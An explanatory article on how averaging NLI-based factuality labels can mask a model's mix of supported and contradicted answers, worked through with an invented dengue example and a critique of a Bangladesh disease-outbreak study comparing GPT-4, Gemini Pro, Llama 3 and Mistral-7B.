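# When a language model's average factuality score hides both many supported and many contradicted answers

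## What is a mean factuality score the mean of?

Factuality evaluation tests a language model's answers against information the tester trusts. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text whether or not the content is true, and researchers call the false or unfounded statements in it hallucinations. To measure how often a model hallucinates, testers commonly ask it a fixed set of questions and compare each answer with a reference, which is a trusted text or a known correct answer. They label each answer, convert the labels into numbers and publish the average. The average makes models easy to rank, but it loses information, because a model that is often right and often wrong can have the same average as one that is rarely either.

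An invented case shows what goes into the average. Suppose the question is "What happened in Sorrel Bay's dengue outbreak of 2019?" and the reference passage reads: "Sorrel Bay recorded 412 cases of dengue in 2019. The town's health office opened two fever clinics that August." Three models answer:

- "Sorrel Bay had more than 400 dengue cases in 2019."
- "Sorrel Bay had fewer than 100 dengue cases in 2019."
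- "Most of the people who caught dengue in Sorrel Bay in 2019 were children."

The passage supports the answer of more than 400 cases and contradicts the answer of fewer than 100. It neither supports nor contradicts claims about the children.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of sorting pairs of texts in this way. One text is the premise, here the reference, and the other is the hypothesis, here the model's answer. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, define three labels. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is true, contradiction if it must be false whenever the premise is true, and neutral otherwise. For the people who wrote their example sentences, they described these as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and "might be correct".

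Entailment runs in one direction. *Factuality*, a set of university lecture slides by O'Connor (2025), gives the example that "I saw a red cat" entails "I saw a cat", but not the reverse. In the same way, "there were 412 cases" entails "there were more than 400 cases", but "more than 400" could mean some other number. Giving a grader the two texts in the wrong order would therefore change the label.

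An answer also doesn't have to be complete to be entailed. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, illustrate the labels with a reference summary of the Apollo 11 mission. An answer in which the astronauts land on Mars is a contradiction, a correct paraphrase is an entailment, and a sentence about airline safety is neutral. Another candidate answer is just the statement that Apollo 11 landed Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin on the Moon. They class it as incomplete, but it still follows from the reference.

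The definitions of these labels are clearer than the way people apply them. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) had crowdworkers write sentences to go with photo captions. A caption about two dogs running through a field entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch" and is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". The team collected five labels for each of 56,951 pairs, and all five matched in only 58% of them. People agreed least about neutral, which scored 0.60, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction, on a scale that corrects for chance and has 1 as perfect agreement.

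Part of the trouble is that two texts contradict each other only if they are about the same thing. As Bowman and colleagues point out, a sentence saying that a boat sank in the Pacific conflicts with one saying that a boat sank in the Atlantic only if both mean the same boat. If an answer about Sorrel Bay left out the year, a grader would likewise have to decide whether it was about the same thing as the reference text.

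### What gets graded, and who grades it

Each Sorrel Bay answer is one sentence that makes one claim. Real answers are often paragraphs long, so the tester has to decide whether to label the whole answer, each sentence or each claim.

Grading an answer as a whole is simple but can be harsh. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of factuality tests from Google, grades each answer to a question about an image on whether it covers the essential facts and, separately, on whether it contradicts anything. One model's long description of a mural covered all four essential facts but still counted as a contradiction because it said the artist's signature was in white text, while the reference had it in black.

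Scoring each sentence as a unit is not much more reliable. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that sentences from the ChatGPT of the time contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore break an answer into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and compute the percentage that Wikipedia supports. If an answer passed only when all of it was supported, two of their sample biographies of the actress Bridget Moynahan would both score zero, but by atomic fact they score 66.7% and 10.0%. Averaging within an answer also affects later comparisons between answers, because a half-right answer can get a middling score.

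Splitting can also go too far. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population in 2026 at 64.5 million, excluding the overseas departments. Shortening it to "France has a population of 64.5 million" removes the date and the exclusion, which a checker needs. But if the sentence is scored as a single unit, a wrong year makes the whole sentence fail. *TriQua* therefore counts the core claim and each of its qualifiers as separate units, so that if the year is wrong, only one of the three units fails.

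Both of these claim-based scores have only two outcomes, supported and unsupported, so they don't show how many claims are contradicted. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine attached. About 43% directly contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Another 23% were errors that emerged only from reading the whole page, often because Wikipedia didn't mention something it should have mentioned if it were true. A two-outcome score counts both kinds as unsupported. Liu and colleagues start with labels that include contradiction and neutral, then merge those two into unsupported.

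The cheapest of the three main options for the grader is a small classifier trained only for NLI. Facebook's *bart-large-mnli* has 407 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far fewer than current chatbots have, and was trained on the 433,000 sentence pairs that Williams and colleagues assembled. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings* (Hasan, 2026) used this classifier to give one label to each of 400 answers about disease outbreaks in Bangladesh. Such classifiers make errors, which need checking before anyone draws strong conclusions from the labels.

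A second option, now routine, is to prompt a large language model to do the grading. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, lists large-model graders for many of its current tests. These graders can work well when answers are short. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) read 300 graded answers themselves and disagreed with the model's grade on two.

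The remaining option is to have people check the facts, which is slow and expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have each biography labelled. Two people independently labelled a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on which model wrote them.

### From labels to a mean and a standard deviation

To average the labels, Hasan counts a contradiction as 1, a neutral answer as 3 and an entailment as 5. The mean score ranges from 1.0, when the reference contradicts every answer, to 5.0, when it supports every answer. The three Sorrel Bay answers would score 5, 1 and 3.

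The labels themselves do not determine these numbers. Putting neutral exactly halfway means judging that a move from contradicted to neutral is worth as much as a move from neutral to supported. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) make the same judgement with different numbers in *AA-Omniscience*, where a correct answer scores +1, an incorrect one −1 and anything else 0. Wei and colleagues suggest leaving the penalty for a wrong answer open. If the penalty is 9, one wrong answer cancels nine right ones, so a model must get more than 90% of its attempts right to score above zero.

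Now suppose one model answers five questions and scores 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1. The mean is the sum divided by the number of scores:

(5 + 5 + 3 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 3

A mean of 3 is the score of a neutral answer, yet only one of the five answers was neutral. The variance measures how far the scores lie from their mean. To get it, subtract the mean from each score, which gives 2, 2, 0, −2 and −2. Square these distances so that the negative ones do not cancel the positive ones, and average the squares:

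(4 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4) / 5 = 3.2

The variance is in squared points, which are hard to picture. Its square root, the standard deviation (SD), is back on the original scale:

√3.2 ≈ 1.79

So a typical answer from this model lies about 1.8 points from the mean, on a scale only 4 points long. Five neutral answers would also have a mean of 3, with an SD of zero. (Many programs divide the squares by one less than the number of scores, to allow for the scores being a sample. Here that would give a variance of 4 and an SD of 2. With a hundred answers the two versions of the SD differ by about half a percent, so the choice hardly matters.)

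The distribution of the scores is the count at each value: two answers at 1, one at 3 and two at 5. A peak is a value with a higher count than the values next to it. This distribution has peaks at 1 and 5, with a dip at 3. If the scores had been 5, 3, 3, 3 and 1, the mean would still be 3, but there would be a single peak, at 3. Five answers are far too few to establish the shape of a distribution, since changing a single label could remove the dip.

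### What the labels leave open about truth

A neutral answer may be true. For example, most of Sorrel Bay's dengue patients may have been children, but the passage doesn't give their ages. The number of neutral answers therefore depends on how much the reference covers as well as on the model. In an example from Min and colleagues, PerplexityAI wrote that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of *Românul*. Wikipedia confirms this on its page about *Românul* but not on its page about Arbore, and the human checkers marked the claim as unsupported.

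A contradicted answer is false only if the reference is right. If the health office later revised its figure from 412 to 87, the model that wrote "fewer than 100" was correct but still gets a 1. Likewise, a supported answer can be false if the reference is wrong.

Even carefully built tests contain faulty questions. Wei and colleagues built SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, and kept a question only when two people had independently arrived at the same answer. They still estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty. In one case, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. For *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of the test, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) removed 145 of the 1,218 questions that had survived their other filters, or 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. That percentage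 is not a fair estimate for the original test, because the earlier filters favoured questions that leading models had got wrong, and these would tend to include more questions with wrong reference answers.

### The labels of short-answer tests

SimpleQA and similar tests label answers correct, incorrect or not attempted, rather than using NLI labels. The reference answer is a name, a date or a number. Wei and colleagues illustrate the labels with the question of which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is an answer that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may also have scored. "I don't know" is not attempted.

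"Correct" closely matches "entailment", and "incorrect" closely matches "contradiction", but "not attempted" is a looser match for "neutral". The answer about children in Sorrel Bay was neutral because it made a definite claim that the reference didn't cover, whereas "I don't know" makes no claim. So a model with a given share of "neutral" labels on an NLI test may behave quite differently from one with the same share of "not attempted" labels on a short-answer test.

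Short-answer tests also differ in how they grade incomplete answers. Haas and colleagues include a question about the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, with 24 June 1896 as the reference answer. Suppose a model replies "June 1896". Under the definitions of Wei and colleagues, this counts as not attempted, because it omits part of the reference answer but doesn't contradict it. Jackson and colleagues have a fourth label, partially correct, for accurate answers without enough detail, which would fit this reply. The grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026), which reuses SimpleQA, classify incomplete answers as incorrect.

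## Which study reported this pattern, and what did it find?

Hasan, who works in electrical and computer engineering at North South University in Dhaka, tested what language models know about the history of disease outbreaks in Bangladesh and reported this pattern in Google's Gemini Pro. Most medical tests of language models are about diagnosis or treatment, but health planners also need to know what happened in earlier outbreaks, and in poorer countries the records are often late or scattered. Bangladesh had its deadliest dengue epidemic in 2023 and has repeated outbreaks of Nipah, a virus that kills a large share of the people it infects.

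### The questions and the models

Hasan took passages on COVID-19, dengue, Nipah and chikungunya from World Health Organization reports and journal articles. The study used four models, OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro, Meta's Llama 3 and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, which is a small model. Hasan gave each model a passage on a different disease and told it to write 25 questions based on the text. All four models then answered all 100 questions with the same prompt template and settings, producing 400 answers.

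Hasan had the models write the questions they were tested on, to give each model an equal part in the test and to reduce human bias in the questions, but does not mention anyone checking the questions afterwards. It is also unclear whether each model wrote about all four diseases or only one. If each wrote about only one, an apparent difference between diseases could be a difference between question writers.

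All four models are out of date. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives GPT-4 a shutdown date of October 23, 2026, and OpenAI plans to shut down the newer GPT-5 on December 11. Hasan doesn't specify the version of GPT-4 or Gemini Pro, but Google stopped supporting Gemini 1.0 Pro in February 2025 and shut down Gemini 1.5 Pro that September. Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B 0.3* page lists that model as retired since March 2025. Meta has moved from Llama 3 to Llama 4 and then, as Fortune (2026) reported, to Muse Spark. The results therefore don't show how today's chatbots perform. They are still a good example because, with 100 answers per model, every percentage is also a count, so anyone can check the arithmetic.

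### The NLI results

Each answer was checked against the passage its question was based on. Of Hasan's 400 answers, the classifier *bart-large-mnli* labelled 246 neutral, 131 contradicted and 23 supported. The neutral rates in this table are 100% minus the other two rates; the remaining figures are Hasan's.

| Model | Mean score | SD | Entailment rate | Neutral rate | Contradiction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
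| GPT-4 | 2.24 | 0.976 | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.58 | 1.565 | 22% | 35% | 43% |
| Llama 3 | 2.50 | 0.870 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.52 | 0.904 | 1% | 74% | 25% |

Gemini Pro has the best mean factuality score of the four models, but its answers also contradict the reference most often. Its mean is still the best because it gave 22 of the 23 supported answers in the study. Someone who saw only the means would pick it as the most factual model and miss the contradictions.

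All four models averaged below 3, the score for a neutral answer (such as one that is true but irrelevant), because each model had more contradicted answers than supported ones. Even Gemini Pro, the best of the four, had about two contradicted answers for each supported one.

The rankings could easily change with another set of questions, but Gemini Pro's unusual mix of labels would probably remain. Gemini Pro leads Mistral-7B by 0.06 points, and the two would have tied if the classifier had labelled three of Gemini Pro's neutral answers as contradictions. Gemini Pro also has the highest contradiction rate, at 43%. If the 100 questions are like a random sample of the questions one could ask, that rate is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and GPT-4's is only 5 points lower. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 18-point gap between Gemini Pro and the two models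 at 25%, or for the gap between 22 supported answers and one or none.

The table is at least internally consistent. The rates reproduce all four means, and all four SDs if the sum of squared deviations is divided by 99 rather than 100. Hasan takes Gemini Pro's large SD to confirm a "bimodal pattern", but a large SD alone doesn't prove that a distribution has two peaks.

Hasan's explanations for the results are guesses that the study didn't test. One is that models hedge on specialised questions, which would account for all the neutral labels. But the Sorrel Bay answer about children was neutral without any hedging. Hasan also suggests that GPT-4 had no supported answers and many contradicted ones because training on human ratings taught it to sound confident even when it lacked evidence. But Llama 3 had no supported answers either, and Hasan describes it as stable and predictable.

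### Is an unpredictable model worse than a mediocre one?

Hasan argues that when people have few ways to check an answer, unpredictability "may represent a greater risk than uniformly moderate performance". On this view, Llama 3's consistency could make it a better choice than Gemini Pro for a public health service.

A health worker who can't tell Gemini Pro's supported answers from its contradicted ones has to treat them all alike, and the supported answers may lead the worker to trust the contradicted ones. A model with steady quality is easier to plan around, since people can learn how far to rely on it.

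But the steady models in this study weren't moderately good. Of Llama 3's 100 answers, the passage supported none, contradicted 25, and neither supported nor contradicted 75. Gemini Pro gave 22 more supported answers than Llama 3 and 18 more contradicted ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a wrong answer harms compared with how much a right one helps, which will differ between, say, a school project and a decision about where to send vaccines. Hasan didn't study what people did with the answers, so the claim about risk is an argument rather than a finding.

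### The composite score

Besides the NLI labels, Hasan used two measures. The first is the similarity between an answer and its reference passage. A small program called *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* turns each text into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, measures how alike the texts are. The second measure is a grade from a language model. Hasan planned to have GPT-4 and Gemini Pro score every answer 1, 3 or 5 on reasoning, factual accuracy, hallucination and completeness.

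The composite puts the three together, with each on a scale from 0 to 1:

composite = 0.5 × NLI score + 0.3 × similarity to the reference + 0.2 × judge score

On this composite, Gemini Pro drops from first place to last. It scores 0.405, behind GPT-4 at 0.409, Llama 3 at 0.453 and Mistral-7B at 0.507. Half of the composite is the same mean score, on which Gemini Pro does best, so its low rank has to come from the other half. The formula has no term for contradictions or for spread, so the low rank doesn't show that the composite reflects the contradictions the mean had hidden.

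The similarity term counts against Gemini Pro, but similarity is a poor guide to truth. "Sorrel Bay had fewer than 100 dengue cases in 2019" is very similar to a passage that reports 412 cases, but it is wrong. In Hasan's results, Mistral-7B's answers were the most similar to the references, but only one was supported by them. Gemini Pro's answers were the least similar, and 22 were supported.

The judge term is a bigger problem, because its scores weren't real. Hasan discloses that a file was missing when the analysis ran and that the scores were "synthetically generated". Hasan also mentions a full paper with the actual scores, but gives no figures from it.

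It is possible to estimate what the composite would look like without them. Rescaling the mean so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1 turns Gemini Pro's 2.58 into (2.58 − 1) / 4 = 0.395. The first two terms of the formula then give:

0.5 × 0.395 + 0.3 × 0.672 = 0.399

The same sum for the other models gives this comparison:

| Model | Rescaled mean | Similarity to reference | NLI and similarity terms only | Published composite |
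|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.751 | 0.415 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3 | 0.375 | 0.717 | 0.403 | 0.453 |
| GPT-4 | 0.310 | 0.701 | 0.365 | 0.409 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.395 | 0.672 | 0.399 | 0.405 |

Without the synthetic scores, Gemini Pro would rank third, close behind Llama 3 and well ahead of GPT-4. This is only a reconstruction, because Hasan doesn't explain the rescaling. The published total implies that the judge added only about 0.005 of a possible 0.2 to Gemini Pro's score, so the program may not have followed the printed formula exactly. Even if the published scores are correct, the last place means little, because the gap between Gemini Pro and GPT-4 is 0.0045, about 2% of the typical spread of the scores.

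Hasan also computed a risk score that does take contradictions into account, combining them with the judge's hallucination scores. Gemini Pro has the highest risk, at 0.553. GPT-4 scores lower than Llama 3 (0.526 against 0.535), even though it contradicted the reference 38 times and Llama 3 did so 25 times. The synthetic judge scores are the likely reason, though Hasan doesn't give the weights.

### Other weaknesses

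The synthetic scores also undermine one of the paper's main conclusions about method. Hasan found almost no correlation (0.015, where 1 would be perfect) between the contradiction labels and the judge's hallucination scores, and concluded that the two methods detect different things, so testers should use both. But made-up scores with no connection to the answers would also show almost no correlation. Hasan cites the 0.906 correlation between the NLI scores and the composite as evidence that the composite is valid, but this is weak evidence because the NLI score makes up half of the composite.

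Real judge scores would have had their own problem, because GPT-4 and Gemini Pro would have been grading themselves and their competitors. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found that each favoured its own output to some degree. The bias was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and relatively weak in GPT-4o. These models are newer than the ones a reader would take "GPT-4" and "Gemini Pro" to mean, but using a judge that wasn't itself being evaluated would avoid the question of self-preference.

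It is also unclear what the classifier graded. Hasan writes that it labelled "each response", but the results refer to 400 "sentences", 100 from each model. Both descriptions would be accurate if every answer was one sentence long. If the answers were longer, the classifier may have read them whole or read one sentence from each, chosen in a way Hasan doesn't explain. Hasan also doesn't state which text was the premise and which was the hypothesis.

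The paper also contains mistakes. Hasan writes that the standard deviation of Gemini Pro's composite scores (0.244) is "more than double" Llama 3's (0.153), but it is 1.6 times as large. Hasan presents this wider spread as further confirmation of the split, but much of that spread must come from the NLI scores included in the composite, so it is mostly the same evidence again. The paper's summary of findings ranks GPT-4 last on the composite and lists it as the only model with no supported answers, but in the results table Gemini Pro is last and Llama 3 also has no supported answers.

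For each question, Hasan measured how similar the four models' answers were to one another, and counted the question as highly divergent if the average similarity was below 0.65. Of the 25 questions about COVID-19, 18 were highly divergent, and none of the other 75 were. Hasan attributes this to official advice changing quickly during the pandemic, so that the models learned from texts that disagreed. That is plausible, but similarity doesn't measure accuracy, because the models could word correct answers differently or all make the same mistake. Gemini Pro and Mistral-7B gave the most similar answers of any pair, but their contradiction rates were 43% and 25%.

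Hasan attributes most of the variation in the composite to the questions and topics rather than the models, but reports the NLI labels only as totals for each model. A breakdown by disease would be more useful for understanding the split. If most of Gemini Pro's contradicted answers were about COVID-19 and most of its supported ones about dengue, users could know when to be careful. The data and scripts are available only on request, so readers can't check from the paper what Gemini Pro's 43 contradicted answers were about or whether they were wrong.

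## How can a high mean hide many contradictions?

A mean score can hide contradictions because supported answers cancel them out. To see how, write e for the entailment rate, n for the neutral rate and c for the contradiction rate, each as a fraction of all graded answers. A contradicted answer counts 1, a neutral one 3 and a supported one 5, so the mean M is:

M = 1c + 3n + 5e

Every answer has exactly one label, so the three rates add up to 1, and n equals 1 − e − c. Substituting that for n gives:

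M = c + 3(1 − e − c) + 5e = 3 + 2(e − c)

A model with only neutral answers therefore scores 3. In a test of 100 questions, turning a neutral answer into a supported one adds 0.02 to the mean, and turning it into a contradicted one takes 0.02 away. The formula gives exactly the means that Hasan published:

- GPT-4: 3 + 2(0 − 0.38) = 2.24
- Gemini Pro: 3 + 2(0.22 − 0.43) = 2.58
- Llama 3: 3 + 2(0 − 0.25) = 2.50
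- Mistral-7B: 3 + 2(0.01 − 0.25) = 2.52

The mean depends only on the difference between e and c, so raising both by the same amount does not change it. Mistral-7B had 1 supported answer, 74 neutral ones and 25 contradicted ones. If 20 of the neutral answers had been supported and another 20 contradicted, the counts would be 21, 34 and 45, and the mean would still be 2.52. Gemini Pro's actual counts were close to these, at 22, 35 and 43. It had 21 more supported answers and 18 more contradicted ones than Mistral-7B, but the two models' means differ by only 0.06.

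Hasan's means are all low, but the same thing happens near the top of the scale. Three models that each answer 100 questions could all have a mean of 4.2:

| Supported | Neutral | Contradicted | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 70 | 20 | 10 | 4.2 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 4.2 |

A small change is then enough to put the wrong model on top, at least for someone who mainly wants to avoid contradictions. A model with 82 supported and 18 contradicted answers has a mean of 4.28, so it ranks above the model in the first row, which has no contradictions at all. (Some of that model's 40 neutral answers could still be false.)

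Other measures that subtract contradictions from entailments have the same problem. In *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, Kabongo and Guigue (2025) tested six systems that explain why a shopper might like a product. They compared the statements in each explanation with statements from the shopper's review. Their "coherence score" is a classifier's probability of entailment minus its probability of contradiction. For toys, a system called Att2Seq averaged 0.005 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its statements may have had little to do with the reviews, or the supported and contradicted ones may have cancelled out. Kabongo and Guigue also publish an entailment score, 0.092 here, but subtracting one score from the other doesn't give the contradiction rate, because each score uses whichever review statement gives the highest value, and that may be a different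 statement for each.

### How many contradictions can a given mean hide?

If a tester publishes only the mean M, a reader can still work out limits on the contradiction rate c. Rearranging the formula gives the difference d = e − c = (M − 3)/2, so the entailment rate e is c + d.

Neither rate can be negative, so c is at least 0 and, when d is negative, at least −d. The two rates also can't add up to more than 1, which means that 2c + d is at most 1. Together these limits give:

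max(0, −d) ≤ c ≤ (1 − d)/2

A mean of 4.2 gives a d of 0.6, so the contradiction rate can be anywhere from 0 to 20%. Gemini Pro's mean of 2.58 gives a d of −0.21, so its contradiction rate can be anywhere from 21% to 60.5%.

| Mean | d | Lowest possible contradiction rate | Highest possible contradiction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | −0.21 | 21% | 60.5% |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 3.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 37.5% |
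| 4.2 | 0.6 | 0% | 20% |
| 4.8 | 0.9 | 0% | 5% |

If the mean score is M, the highest possible rate of contradicted answers is (5 − M)/4, so a higher mean leaves less room for contradictions. A mean of 4.8 is good evidence that there are few, since it allows at most 5%. But many published scores are lower, and even 5% could be too many for some uses.

A model with a higher mean can also contradict the reference more often. For example, a model with 95 supported answers and 5 contradicted ones has a mean of 4.8, while a model with 10 supported answers and 90 neutral ones has a mean of 3.2. The second model is far less useful, but it has fewer contradictions. When both means are 3 or higher, no gap between them guarantees that the higher-scoring model contradicts the reference less often, because the lower-scoring one may have no contradictions.

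Hasan published the rates as well as the means, so we can see where each model falls within its range. The mean hides almost nothing about three of the models. GPT-4 and Llama 3 have the lowest contradiction rates that their means allow, at 38% and 25%, and Mistral-7B's 25% is one point above its minimum of 24%. The mean hides a great deal about Gemini Pro, whose 43% is 22 points above its minimum because 22 supported answers offset 22 contradicted ones.

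### What happens when a model commits more often?

Another way to break down the mean is to ask how often a model's answers are either supported or contradicted, and how often those answers are supported. Call the first quantity the committed share, k = e + c, and the second the supported fraction, p = e/k. Then e is kp, c is k(1 − p), and the formula becomes:

M = 3 + 2k(2p − 1)

"Committed" only describes the label here, since a neutral answer can be just as definite.

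| Model | Committed share (k) | Supported fraction (p) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 0.65 | 0.34 | 2.58 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.52 |

When Gemini Pro committed, the reference supported it about a third of the time, compared with once in 26 times for Mistral-7B. But Gemini Pro committed two and a half times as often, which lowered its mean. If it had committed only as often as Mistral-7B, with the same supported fraction, its mean would have been 2.83 and its contradiction rate about 17%. If Mistral-7B had kept its own supported fraction but committed as often as Gemini Pro, its mean would have been 1.80.

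Committing more often lowers the mean whenever p is below one half. A committed answer scores 5 with probability p and 1 otherwise, so on average it scores:

5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p

A neutral answer scores 3. A committed answer scores 5 if it is supported and 1 if it is contradicted, so if p is the probability of support, it scores 1 + 4p on average. This is more than 3 only if p is above one half. If p is exactly one half, the mean is 3 however often the model commits, so a model with 50 supported and 50 contradicted answers would tie with one that gives 100 neutral answers.

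When more than half of a model's committed answers are supported, committing more often raises both the mean and the number of contradictions. Suppose 80% of a model's committed answers are supported. If it commits on half of its answers, its mean is 3.6 and its contradiction rate is 10%. If it commits on all of them, its mean rises to 4.2 and its contradiction rate doubles to 20%. A developer who tracked only the mean would see an improvement and miss the added contradictions.

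This assumes that p stays the same as k rises. A real model might commit first on the questions it handles best, and then the extra answers would be right less often than the earlier ones. The mean rises only if more than half of the extra answers are supported.

Tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else encourage guessing more strongly than the 1, 3, 5 coding does. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that on these tests, a model that says "I don't know" always has a lower expected score than one that gives its best guess. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. With the 1, 3, 5 coding, the same guess would score 1.4 on average, while "I don't know", counted as neutral, would score 3. This coding therefore penalises bad guesses, even though the average can hide them.

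Accuracy scores, too, can combine how often a model answers with how often it is right. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) gave Qwen and DeepSeek models mathematics problems and limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The Qwen models stopped without a final answer on 49 of 450 attempts, and the DeepSeek models on 5 of 300. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, none of the DeepSeek models ran out of room before giving a final answer. An accuracy score counts a missing answer as wrong, so some of the difference in accuracy could come from the length limit.

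### Are the three labels evenly spaced?

The scores 1, 3 and 5 put neutral exactly halfway between contradicted and supported. Data are ordinal when the categories have an order but no known distances between them. In an opinion survey, for example, the step from "completely disagree" to "moderately disagree" may seem much smaller to a respondent than the step from "moderately disagree" to "moderately agree", even if the survey numbers these answers 1, 2 and 3 (Bürkner and Vuorre, 2019).

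Gemini Pro's first place depends on the spacing. This table keeps contradicted at 1 and supported at 5 and changes only the score for neutral:

| Model | Mean if neutral = 2 | Mean if neutral = 3 | Mean if neutral = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 2.23 | 2.58 | 2.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.78 | 2.52 | 3.26 |
| Llama 3 | 1.75 | 2.50 | 3.25 |
| GPT-4 | 1.62 | 2.24 | 2.86 |

Gemini Pro loses its lead to Mistral-7B if neutral counts as more than about 3.15, and it comes last if neutral counts as more than about 4.26. The other three models always stay in the same order.

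*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) gives a general condition for when changing the spacing between the values assigned to labels can't reverse a result. With two models and three labels, one model has the higher mean under any spacing if it has at least as many supported answers and no more contradicted ones, and does better on at least one of the two counts. Mistral-7B meets this condition against Llama 3, and Llama 3 meets it against GPT-4. Gemini Pro doesn't meet it against any of them, since it has more supported answers and more contradicted ones than each of the others. When one model has more of both than another, the spacing determines which has the higher mean, so the choice of values matters most for models whose contradictions the mean hides.

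Psychologists have studied this problem mainly in surveys. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) looked at articles in three leading psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales, which ask people to rate things on a few ordered levels. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the ratings as ordinary numbers. Liddell and Kruschke show that this can produce differences that aren't real, miss ones that are, and even put two groups in the wrong order, and that averaging several ratings doesn't solve the problem.

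*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* assumes that each rating comes from an underlying quality that varies smoothly, and that people choose a category according to which thresholds the quality falls between. The average rating then depends on how spread out the underlying quality is as well as on its average. In one of the paper's figures, one group has a higher underlying average than another but a lower average rating.

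Something like this happens with Hasan's two leading models. Suppose that answer quality follows a bell curve for each model, with the same two thresholds for both. If Mistral-7B's curve has an underlying average of 0 and an SD of 1, Gemini Pro's needs an average of −0.12 and an SD of 3.2 to match its rates. On this analysis, Gemini Pro is slightly worse than Mistral-7B, although its mean score is slightly better. The 0.12 gap is far too small to rank the models, partly because it depends on Mistral-7B's single supported answer. We also have no strong reason to assume a bell curve, especially for a model that might have two separate peaks. But a mean-score lead of 0.06 is clearly too small to rely on when there is much doubt about the scale.

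Treating ordered categories as numbers can also waste data. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, simulated experiments in which people rate computer-generated texts. An analysis that respected the ordering without assuming equal steps needed about 50 texts to detect differences for which the usual analysis needed 100. A larger sample makes up for that loss, but it doesn't correct a ranking that is wrong because it assumes equal spacing. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about leaderboards, which routinely average ordinal scores. It recommends a statistical model that estimates the distances between scores and accounts for hard questions and strict graders.

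When language models give the ratings, even the order of the levels may not be reliable. *Rating the Raters* (2026) fitted the steps between levels on several rating scales and found some out of order, including one on the scale for insults. The models still agreed with one another on most of the scales, so agreement between graders isn't enough to show that a scale works.

### Is neutral really the midpoint?

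The definition of neutral gives no reason to put it halfway between supported and contradicted, since having too little information to judge a claim doesn't make the claim half true. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) argues that the label also wrongly combines pairs where the premise leaves the matter open with pairs that end up neutral because people read them in conflicting ways.

There is some evidence for placing neutral near the midpoint, though. In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers how likely each hypothesis was to be true given its premise, using sentence pairs from Bowman and colleagues' photo-caption data. The average was 93% for pairs labeled entailment, 42.5% for neutral and 2% for contradiction. Rescaling these averages so that contradiction is 1 and entailment is 5 puts neutral at about 2.8. With that spacing,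 Gemini Pro would lead Mistral-7B by about 0.15 points instead of 0.06.

But the average covers a wide range. For the premise "A man is singing into a microphone", people gave "A man performs a song" a 95% chance of being true, and gave only a 0.6% chance to the man singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. Both hypotheses were labeled neutral. A model's neutral answers should therefore score above 2.8 if they are mostly safe inferences, and below 2.8 if they are mostly unlikely, invented details. Chen and colleagues' averages come from everyday scenes, and nobody knows whether neutral answers about disease outbreaks are true as often.

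### When is it reasonable to average?

Researchers disagree about how much unequal spacing matters in practice. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, report wide agreement that researchers shouldn't treat a single survey rating as an ordinary number, but no such agreement about totals and averages of several related ratings. A factuality score over 100 questions looks more like the disputed case, since it combines many ratings of the same model.

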